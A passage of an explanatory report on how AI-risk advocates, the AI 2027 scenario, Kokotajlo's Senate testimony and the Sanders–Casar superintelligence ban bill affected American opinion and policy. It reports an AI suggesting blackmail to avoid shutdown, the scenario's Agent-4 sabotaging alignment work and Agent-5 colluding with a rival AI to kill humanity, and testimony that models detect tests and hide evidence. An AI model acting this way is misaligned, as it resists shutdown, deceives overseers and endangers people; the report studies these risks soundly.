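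Parents' worries don't depend on superintelligence either. When YouGov asked about technology in general, 79% of Americans were concerned about its effect on children's development, and 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race.

Opposition to data centres is more practical. In YouGov's poll from the end of May 2026, 60% opposed building one in their own community. In a poll reported by RealClearPolling, 29% of voters said their biggest concern as AI improves was higher electricity costs, while 24% said blackouts and 21% said job losses. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) found that a majority opposed building more.

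The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing professionals who work on AI safety, has asked people to rank their worries about AI. Extinction came last, after job losses and the effect on human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The result is fairly credible because Seismic would presumably have preferred a different one. It means the rationalist voices can't take much credit for public anger at the AI industry, even where that anger helps their cause.

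### How much voters care

A voter can believe that AI will cause extinction and still choose a candidate for other reasons. In The Argument's survey, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as an important issue. They made up nearly all of the voters who thought extinction likely.

Tharp (2026), in *Washington wakes to the politics of doom*, reports that Blue Rose Research, which studies American voters, ranked AI 29th among voters' issues by importance, far behind the cost of living. AI had nevertheless risen more than any other issue over the past year. Candidates still seem to treat it as a low priority. Tharp checked the websites of 26 candidates in 13 fairly close Senate races and found that six listed AI as an issue and three others mentioned only data centres. Coxon's resignation thread had more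 than 170 million views, but only a handful of Senate candidates in battleground states had commented on it or on AI safety within the week.

Most people want the government to do more about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in the summer that 68% thought it had done too little, up slightly from 65% in February and March. Among Democrats the summer figure was 80%. But if voters care more about 28 other things, an official can ignore their views on AI with little political risk. This helps explain why members of Congress praised the book in private but stayed silent in public.

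How much people care about an issue can change much faster than what they believe about it. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, compared AI to abortion before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. Polls had shown that ending Roe was unpopular, but they were a poor guide to how badly it would hurt Republicans. Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argued that the danger of AI stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and Yank-Jacobs feared that only a crisis would change that. If they are right, campaigners can persuade people years before an event makes the belief politically important, and polls taken before the event would make the campaign look like a failure.

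### Films, videos and paid creators

Most people who have heard the rationalist case probably didn't get it from a book. According to the Inquirer, wealthy donors spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take AI risk seriously, and then some AI safety groups turned to the general public. *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the danger of superhuman AI, is the best-known film of this period, and its trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube. The trailer prominently features Jeffrey Ladish, who argued against "death with dignity" in 2022 and now runs the research nonprofit Palisade. Ladish also appeared with Sanders in a viral video. The careers organization 80,000 Hours made a video about the book and a long video explainer of AI 2027.

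Other groups support people who already have an audience. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley ran for eight weeks and took about a dozen experienced creators, including former climate activists and someone who used to make videos about novels. Fellows had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include automation at work as well as catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly posts about AI and jobs for an audience that is about 70% women, many of them in Africa and the African diaspora.

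ControlAI reaches far more people through videos it sponsors directly than through its own YouTube channel. All the videos on its channel got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects about AI safety and, according to its application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month. Neither organization is a rationalist-origin voice, so rationalists can take credit for only part of this audience, even though the videos often repeat arguments that rationalists made first.

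Watching a video is weak evidence of being persuaded by it. Green took ControlAI's sponsorship and interviewed one of the book's authors, but told the Inquirer that he still leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. If the presenter remains unconvinced, many viewers probably do too. Drew Spartz, who runs the AI safety channel Species, made a video about a test in which Anthropic's chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video drew few views until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, after which it reached 10 million. That increase shows which title people click on, but not what they believed after watching.

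To separate the two, researchers could show one of these videos to a random half of a sample, then ask everyone the YouGov question and ideally ask it again a month later. They would need roughly 4,000 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting a three-point difference.

### The largest effect the book could have had

It is possible to put a rough ceiling on what the book did by itself. Scott Alexander expected the full argument to reach tens of thousands of people. Suppose, generously, that the book sold 100,000 copies, all to different American adults. Suppose also that none of them worried about extinction before and that every one of them did afterwards. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so national concern would rise by

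100,000 ÷ 270,000,000 ≈ 0.04 percentage points.

No ordinary poll could detect this effect. A sample of 1,100 people would probably not include any buyers. Even if a million buyers were persuaded, the result would rise by less than 0.4 percentage points, a tenth of the usual margin of error. The real effect must be smaller, because many buyers already agreed.

The change among liberals is far larger. If about a quarter of adults call themselves liberal, a 19-point rise means about 13 million more liberals were worried in September 2026 than in 2023. For the book to explain the whole rise, each of its 100,000 buyers would have had to convince about 130 liberals whom nobody else convinced. Some of the rise may also have come before the book was published.

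Interviews reached more people than the book did, but still too few to explain the change among liberals. Suppose that ten million different adults watched one of the authors' interviews and that one in ten changed their mind, a very high rate for a single conversation. That would be one million people, or about 0.4 percentage points. At the same rate, the authors would have needed an audience of 130 million, nearly half the adults in the country, to produce the change among liberals.

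Only television news, well-known politicians and ordinary conversation reach enough people to shift public opinion. A book can still matter if it persuades a few people with large audiences, such as a senator with millions of followers. Voters who then changed their minds would credit the senator, and most would never have heard of Yudkowsky.

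## AI 2027 and the officials who read it

A few powerful readers can matter more than millions of others, and AI 2027 had at least one. Seven weeks after the scenario appeared in April 2025, Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read it. In September 2026 its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Both events clearly show access to officials, but it is much less certain that either changed a decision.

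### Who wrote it and how

Kokotajlo, Alexander and three less famous co-authors published *AI 2027* online on April 3, 2025. The scenario's rationalist ties go well beyond Kokotajlo's own history. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, designed the website, and co-author Thomas Larsen had done safety research at MIRI before founding the Center for AI Policy, which advises policymakers in both parties. Another co-author, Eli Lifland, ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people compete to predict world events. The third, Romeo Dean, was finishing two computer science degrees at Harvard and specialized in AI hardware.

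The best reason to listen to the team was a forecast that Kokotajlo posted in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He predicted that AI systems would reason step by step in text, that companies would spend $100 million on a single training run, and that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips. *Introducing AI 2027* also lists his mistakes. The export controls and an AI that beat humans at the board game Diplomacy both arrived in 2022, years earlier than he expected, and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted never came.

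The authors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then discarded the whole draft and did it again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 readers. Up to the end of 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, the authors expected AI to speed up AI research, which made the trends much harder to extend, and they thought events might plausibly move five times faster or slower than in the story. The first ending they reached was a disaster, though they had not set out to write one, so they added a more hopeful ending that starts from the same premises.

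All this detail makes the forecast less likely to come true, as Lifland acknowledges in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). If a story has ten independent steps and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The team accepted this because they wanted readers to be able to say exactly where they disagreed, and they offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios.

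### How the story runs

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that is a few months ahead of its competitors and focuses on building AI that helps with AI research. AI 2027 measures how much this AI speeds up research with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company's researchers improve their algorithms as much in one week with AI as they would in a week and a half without it.

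OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. In March 2027 the company builds Agent-3, which writes code better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. The multiplier rises only to 4, because researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for them to finish. By June it is 10. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, which AI does not speed up at this stage, so overall progress is about (10 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5.5 times as fast as normal. Agent-4 arrives in September. It is better at AI research than any human and raises the multiplier to 50.

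In AI 2027, China's leaders merge their best laboratories around a company called DeepCent, and their spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. DeepCent has much less computing power than OpenBrain but stays about two months behind. When people at OpenBrain or in the White House suggest slowing down, others object that DeepCent would catch up.

In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain loses control of its systems' goals. Training rewards success at hard tasks, but it can reward honesty only where people can check the answers. The company's Agent-4 system comes to treat honesty as a nuisance, much as some chief executives treat regulations. OpenBrain asks Agent-4 to help design its successor, which Agent-4 plans to make loyal to itself. Researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment work, which suggests that Agent-4 has been using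 its intelligence to sabotage that work. The evidence is inconclusive, but a whistleblower gives the researchers' memo to the New York Times, Congress issues subpoenas, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

From this point, *AI 2027* has two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on after some quick fixes. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which becomes an adviser to most of the government. Agent-5 reaches a secret understanding with the Chinese AI, and each persuades its own country's generals that the other side is building terrible weapons. Both countries then let AI run an enormous robot economy, and once the machines no longer need people, they kill them. In the slowdown ending, the company brings its systems back under control, and people survive and live in great abundance. But hardly anyone has a job, and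 a few technology executives and White House officials hold nearly all the power. The authors think slowing down is the better of the two choices, but they do not recommend either path.

### Why it travelled

Officials could find their own offices in AI 2027. The National Security Council gets a briefing on Agent-2, a staffer writes a memo with options ranging from doing nothing to nationalizing OpenBrain, and diplomats sketch an arms control treaty. Each event is dated to the month. A reader who doubts that superintelligence is possible can still ask whether the government would know what to do in May 2027, which is a more natural question for a civil servant than whether alignment is solvable.

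The scenario was easy for journalists to introduce because its lead author had worked at OpenAI. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a newspaper column from the week of publication, says that he left because he thought the company was acting recklessly, and that he had written internal reports there on how the race to human-level AI might unfold. Yoshua Bengio recommended the scenario, while noting that nobody can know the future. Within two weeks, Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) discussed it at length in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*, an episode of the Lawfare podcast, which brought it to a specialist audience in law and national security.

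Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it enjoyable. AI 2027 says "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours". He also lent the project his fame. He compared his appearance with Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast to a Hollywood actor sitting beside an aid expert to discuss a famine.

Kokotajlo's 2021 post was also concrete and gave dates, but few people outside the field noticed it. He had not yet worked at OpenAI and had no popular writer to help him. AI 2027, the sequel, reached millions. By then ChatGPT had made the subject interesting to outsiders, so his time at OpenAI and the writer's help cannot fully explain the larger audience.

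### What Vance said

On May 15, 2025 the New York Times published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, in which the columnist Ross Douthat questioned Kokotajlo about the scenario. Six days later it published *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, an interview that Douthat had recorded in Rome after the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV. When the conversation turned to AI, Vance volunteered, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on". He added that he had not listened to the podcast, so he had come across the scenario in some other way, which he did not specify. A critic on LessWrong pointed out that the scenario contains a lot about the sitting vice president, which may have given his staff a reason to show it to him.

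Douthat then asked whether the US government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

This exchange is weaker evidence of Vance's view of AI 2027 than it is often taken to be. Douthat brought up the arms race in his question and referred to reasons Vance had already given, so the worry about China was part of the conversation before anyone mentioned a pause. Vance also did not say what he thought of the scenario, whether he believed its account of misalignment, or whether it had changed his mind about anything.

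In February 2025, two months before AI 2027 came out, Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not about AI safety. In May he acknowledged that he did not know whether the government could pause AI development. The change in tone is slight, and the setting could explain it, since a speech to foreign governments leaves less room for doubt than a conversation with a friendly columnist.

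The administration's policy did not change in the direction the authors wanted. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", which called for fewer regulations and faster construction of data centres, though it also asked for research on how to interpret and control AI systems. Vance told The Blaze, a conservative outlet, that America was probably 12 months and perhaps two years ahead of China, and that it might never regain its edge if it let the Chinese catch up. In June 2026, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) still found it unclear how his views on AI and work would translate into policy.

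Vance's example is therefore better evidence of visibility than of influence. He read the scenario, remembered it and mentioned it without prompting. But neither he nor the administration is known to have decided anything differently because of it. He may have argued for caution in private, and if he did, his colleagues may one day write about it in their memoirs.

### A warning about China?

More damagingly, AI 2027 may have influenced officials by making them keener to race with China, which is one of the complaints in the harm view. Alexander's lively rewriting probably made the spies and the arms race more memorable than the passages on training methods.

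The plot does not support the lesson that America must win, though. In the race ending, America is winning, with DeepCent three months behind. Chinese diplomats had raised arms control with the Americans that summer, without success. Now China's leader fears regime change and misaligned AI, so he offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's executives ask the president why he would stop when he is ahead. He agrees with them and continues the race, which ends with everyone dead, even though most of the American public wanted to negotiate.

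AI 2027 rejected this reading in advance. It said that its goal was accuracy and that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation", and a footnote denied any attempt to bring the story about by predicting it. Kokotajlo also interrupted his account of the arms race to tell Douthat that things would go quite badly for humanity if they happened this way.

But readers may forget a disclaimer, and Kokotajlo's explanation of the race was persuasive. He told Douthat that if one country put its superintelligences to work and the other held back, the first would have complete technological dominance within about a year, with fleets of stealth drones and perhaps a way to shoot down nuclear missiles. A hawkish listener could accept all of this and conclude that America must not be the one to hold back.

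A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that if China follows closely behind, America will have to move ahead with fewer safeguards, so a pause that lets China catch up could be catastrophic. This is a fair inference from the story, since OpenBrain's leaders might have stopped if they had been two years ahead instead of two months. The scenario can therefore support tighter controls on chip exports as easily as a treaty, and people who want to beat China or to slow down can both quote it without misrepresenting it.

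Nobody has surveyed officials before and after they read AI 2027, so the claim that it encouraged the race rests on a few remarks. The claim is probably wrong about Vance, because he and the rest of the administration wanted to stay ahead of China before the scenario existed. The stronger criticism is that AI 2027 showed how a race might end in disaster but offered no workable way out, so an official convinced of the danger would not have known what to ask for.

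### The forecasting model and its critics

The date in the title came partly from a statistical model. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon", the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. *AI 2027* reported that the horizon for coding tasks had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since then. It assumed that the doublings would keep getting faster, so that by March 2027 AI could do software tasks that take a person years. It then added time because real work is messier than METR's test tasks.

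Much depends on the assumption about faster doublings. Suppose a system can do one-hour tasks and the horizon doubles every four months. It needs about 11 doublings to reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, and these take 44 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same 11 doublings take only

4 × (1 − 0.9¹¹) ÷ (1 − 0.9) ≈ 27 months.

On that second assumption, the curve of predicted time horizons reaches infinity after 40 months. The two curves are hard to distinguish at the start from a few years of measurements, so the forecast depends heavily on which one the forecaster chooses.

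In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded the point in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, writing that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". People disagreed strongly about whether the doublings would speed up, and nobody knew what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite number would. The AI 2027 team had also replaced a graph in the scenario in December 2025, after finding that they had drawn the original curve incorrectly.

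Even FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines research, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. In the scenario, better coding then leads to faster research. A critic on LessWrong argued that nobody had any idea how much a somewhat better coding model would speed up research, and called the scenario's figures "a wild and optimistic guess".

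The authors moved some way towards these critics. In July 2025 they added a note saying that changes to their model had pushed its median back by a year and a half. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model had. Much of the difference came from lower estimates of how far AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, the step the LessWrong critic had called a guess.

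### From 2027 to 2029 and back

Even on publication day, 2027 was not the date the authors thought as likely as not. It was the most likely single year, but their medians were later, and Alexander suggested that readers treat the scenario as an unusually fast case. He explained that they had kept the date partly because changing it would have been annoying. Kokotajlo's own median has since moved later and then earlier again:

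| When he gave it | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The revisions are easy to misread because they concern different milestones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software. A superhuman AI researcher comes later, when the company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using AI for research. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, needs something close to a superhuman AI researcher. The forecasts moved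 back further in 2025 than the table suggests, because by December Kokotajlo expected even automated coders to arrive later than he had once expected the explosion.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write AI 2027, compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%, and that most of the non-numerical predictions were on schedule. At 65%, the scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, without allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

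The latest revision, on November 10, 2026, was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. All six now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

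They also called it "incredibly urgent" to pause frontier AI or substantially slow it down, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argued that no company was on track to align such a system, and that China would probably be able to steal the recipe for training it.

Other forecasters agreed with the direction but not always with the odds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting to one report when they should have changed their minds months earlier. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* and now works at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert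 before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Kokotajlo thought full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not" in 2027. Patel was surprised by how much the two agreed on, including that civilization needed a plan in either case.

These revisions probably made the authors less credible to people who saw only the headlines. On October 12, 2026, Voss (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that practical limits had forced Kokotajlo to delay his forecast. That revision was nine months old, and he had since moved his dates earlier. Anyone who remembered only the title of AI 2027 would have concluded that its lead author had given up on it. A month later, he and his colleagues announced that 2027 looked right after all.

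Closer readers will find a record that is better than that but still mixed. The team publicly graded its own predictions, published corrections and changed its estimates in both directions, which people who only want to cause alarm seldom do. But in August 2026 even its most aggressive model implied less than a 4% chance of the acceleration that METR reported less than three months later. A model that can be this wrong about the next three months is not a good reason to believe that a milestone will come in one year rather than the next. METR's figure was itself uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

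The scenario's central mechanism, AI speeding up AI research, has held up better than its timeline. In 2025 a reasonable person could doubt that AI would speed up this research much before it could do all the coding. By November 2026, METR estimated that this speedup had already happened. For an official, this matters more than whether the right date is 2027 or 2029, because a government would need years to prepare for either.

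### From forecast to recommendation

In July 2026 the team tried to supply the way out that AI 2027 had lacked. *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, is another long scenario from the AI Futures Project, but it describes what the team says governments should do, not what it expects them to do. Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and Dean wrote it with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Alexander was no longer an author, but he promoted it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a week after America's 250th birthday. He asked what it would take for Americans to remember the arrival of AI alongside the Revolution and D-Day.

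In the scenario, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two countries make a deal that bans runaway intelligence explosions and lets each verify that the other is complying. People use the extra decade to solve alignment, spread the power that AI confers and keep the process reversible. Advanced AI still exists during the delay, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work.

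Plan A answers the worry Vance raised in Rome, that America would pause and China would not, because under a verified agreement neither country has to rely on the other's word. It also answers the critics of AI 2027 by making China a partner. It is harder to say whether China would sign or whether inspectors could catch a hidden data centre, but an official can at least assign people to work on those questions.

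Plan A is milder than MIRI's treaty because it sets a date for building superintelligence and is meant to make the wait safe. A government not convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone might therefore accept Plan A but reject the treaty.

A reader in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum wondered who such documents were for. The reader wrote that politicians neither know nor care what acausal trade is (a speculative theory about bargaining between agents who cannot communicate) and would find much of the scenario too strange to be persuasive. People could enjoy AI 2027 as a thriller, but Plan A is a policy they have to study, and nobody has yet named a senior official who has done so. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he soon changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt Plan A.

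### Kokotajlo at the Senate

On September 30, 2026, at the height of that month's alarm about AI, Kokotajlo testified to the Senate's Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the hearing, and Andy Kim of New Jersey was the senior Democrat. A chair normally chooses the witnesses but lets the minority pick some of them. Kokotajlo thanked both senators and did not say which side had asked for him.

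Kokotajlo (2026) spoke as a lab insider in the prepared talk he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. He introduced himself by his old job at OpenAI and his reasons for leaving, and he never mentioned AI 2027. He twice quoted Dan Selsam, a researcher still at OpenAI, who had written that he barely looked at raw code any more. His main example was one of that summer's incidents, an attack by about a thousand AI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. These choices fit the events view.

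His argument, however, came from the scenario. He told the senators that companies planned to automate AI research, and that humans would end up like the board of directors of a firm staffed entirely by AIs, depending on the AIs to explain what was going on. AI 2027 makes the same comparison. He gave about a 50% chance that companies would automate this research by the end of 2028. He also warned that misaligned systems were becoming harder to catch, because they could increasingly detect when people were testing them, their written reasoning was becoming less informative, and they were getting good enough at hacking to hide the evidence.

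Kokotajlo asked for much more transparency. OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents, with six days on the premises, which he compared to inviting an inspector to Jurassic Park after a death and refusing to discuss the other escaped dinosaurs. He also wanted computing power moved away from automating AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of theirs for AI research and development, and he suggested cutting that to something like 10%. The rest could go to safety research, useful products and lower prices. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all said that the industry should slow frontier development, but he thought none of them had done so in earnest, and he wanted the government to step in.

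This was far less than Plan A. Kokotajlo did not ask for a treaty with China or a halt, which made sense because a subcommittee on disaster management could not have delivered either. Hawley was more interested in making AI companies legally liable for the harm they cause. According to a viewer who watched the whole two hours, Kokotajlo replied that liability was necessary but not enough, because companies have too much to gain from being first and courts act long after the damage.

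By early December Congress had not put either of his requests into law. He had also told the senators that if the companies were slowing down voluntarily, progress towards automated research at OpenAI and Anthropic would visibly slow, but six weeks later METR's estimate for Anthropic pointed the other way.

Many people besides him want AI companies to be more open, so a transparency law would be weak evidence that he had persuaded its sponsors. Hardly anyone else has proposed his other request, a limit on the share of computing power that a company may spend on AI research, so a bill with that limit would be much better evidence that someone in the Senate had listened to him.

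## Bills to ban superintelligence and what governments have adopted

Among American legislators, Senator Bernie Sanders has come closest to MIRI's position. Yudkowsky and Soares briefed him in early 2026, and that September he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. His case is therefore the best test of whether rationalist voices have changed a politician's mind. By early December neither his bill nor a similar one in Britain had become law, and no government had adopted a halt.

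### How Sanders came to want a ban

In the summer of 2025, before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, Sanders told an interviewer that very knowledgeable people feared humans would be unable to control AI. He said he had spoken to one of them that day.

Sanders also wanted to slow AI down for reasons that had little to do with extinction. In February 2026 he spent several days in California, where he and Representative Ro Khanna met leaders of large technology companies. Gambino reported in *‘Slow this thing down’* that the two men would not say which ones. At the end of the trip, Sanders spoke at Stanford, mainly about jobs, people who depend on AI for emotional support, and who would profit. He repeated an earlier call for a moratorium on new data centres, which he said would protect workers while policymakers caught up.

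By mid-March Sanders had also met Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI reported that they and other researchers had briefed him on superintelligence, and that he then released a nine-minute video of the meeting. A two-minute excerpt went viral on Twitter, and was probably the viral video in which Jeffrey Ladish appeared with Sanders. The meeting may well have been part of the California trip, though MIRI didn't give a date or place.

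The video is better evidence than the private praise MIRI reports from other members of Congress, because Sanders chose to show his voters whom he was listening to. But it doesn't show that the briefing changed his mind. He had already been worried for months, which is presumably why he agreed to the meeting, and people other than Yudkowsky and Soares were also briefing him.

His next bill, announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on March 25, proposed a moratorium on AI data centres rather than on superintelligence. He had wanted this moratorium before the Stanford speech. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, his office quoted the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause, as well as Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all said they would like to slow down or would do so if others did. The following week,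 Transformer wrote in *AI populism's safety problem* that AI populism was not quite working out as traditional AI safety people might have hoped.

On April 29 Sanders held the forum at which he complained that the Senate had never seriously discussed the threat. Two of the four speakers were in China. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had criticized Sanders for inviting Chinese scientists. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) quoted Sanders as replying that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down together.

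Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) summarized what four scientists told Sanders. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, thought the risk that unregulated AI would bring down civilization was probably well above 20%. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said governments had done little in response to three years of warnings. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, thought today's systems could already cause a catastrophe. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chairs China's expert committee on governing AI, rejected the idea that China and the United States were in a race. All four agreed that Geoffrey Hinton had not exaggerated in putting the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%.

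None of them came from MIRI, and Zeng explained the danger very differently from Yudkowsky. Zeng's institute has listed 94 classes of threat from AI, and he traced every one to human behaviour in the data that systems learn from, whereas Yudkowsky fears AI with goals that no human ever had.

Twelve days later, on May 11, Sanders released the *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. He urged Trump and Xi to let scientists agree on "redlines" for dangerous behaviour, to make sure AI models are safe, and to make progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence, which he defined as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control." Axios reported that he used the same words when he announced his bill in September.

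The May statement is the most useful document on who persuaded him. It shows that he had the idea of a treaty before the public heard of that summer's AI incidents, so the incidents did not give him the idea, though they may explain why he turned it into a bill. The timing also fits the theory that MIRI persuaded him, since he asked for a treaty two or three months after the briefing and had not made one the centre of his earlier proposals. But he does not say in the statement where he got the idea. He cites the scientists at his forum only for their warning that the world was unprepared, and he presents the treaty as his own view. Tegmark is another plausible source, because the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had organized a public call for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025.

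Sanders also kept listening to other people. In June he spent an hour discussing public ownership of AI with Sam Altman, as Cappelletti and Kim (2026) describe in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting*. That month he introduced a bill to impose a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the proceeds in a public fund. He later wrote to the companies, accusing them of betraying their own promises. The letter (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) quoted commitments by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to pause or stop development if their systems became too dangerous for their safeguards.

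Those promises were central to Sen. Bernie Sanders' case on September 3, when he and Casar announced the bill. His office gave two reasons for acting: the summer's incidents and the companies' failure to keep their word. The announcement did not mention MIRI, Yudkowsky or the book. This is weak evidence that they had no effect, because a senator who wants votes does better to quote the companies' own promises than to cite two authors who predict that everyone will die. The documents show that MIRI had access to Sanders and that he valued it enough to publicize it. It is reasonable to guess that the briefing strengthened a worry he already had. Only he and his staff could say whether he would have asked for a ban without it.

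### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

The bill text that Sanders and Casar unveiled on September 23 would make it a crime to build or deploy superintelligence. According to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), the term covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, even if humans are still better at most things.

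The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had narrowed the definition in three weeks. Their original summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. That would have banned human-level AI as well as superintelligence. On the day they published the summary, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the ban they first proposed would have covered Astra.

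For AI below the level of superintelligence, the bill would pause work on "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans to the department before development and get approval before release. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people, or modify their own functions.

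People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders's office compared to the existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the office called the "corporate death penalty". The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built, and would work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence elsewhere.

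Nobody can say how long the pause would last, because it depends on how quickly a president fills the new department. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who wanted the industry to resume work could appoint people quickly and have them write lenient rules.

### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI published its sample treaty in late 2025 to show that governments could enforce a worldwide halt if they wanted one. Its technical governance team had compared four ways governments could respond to advancing AI and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe.

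The draft treaty relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The limit for further training of an existing model would be lower, at 10²³. People could keep using the AI they already had. The treaty has no end date, and members would keep to it until someone could build superintelligence without the dangers that prompted it.

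A limit on training is useless if nobody knows who has the chips, so anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip widely used to train AI) would have to keep it in a facility open to monitoring. Sixteen chips may sound absurdly few. But suppose that each does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. To reach the treaty's limit, a secret group with 16 of them would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

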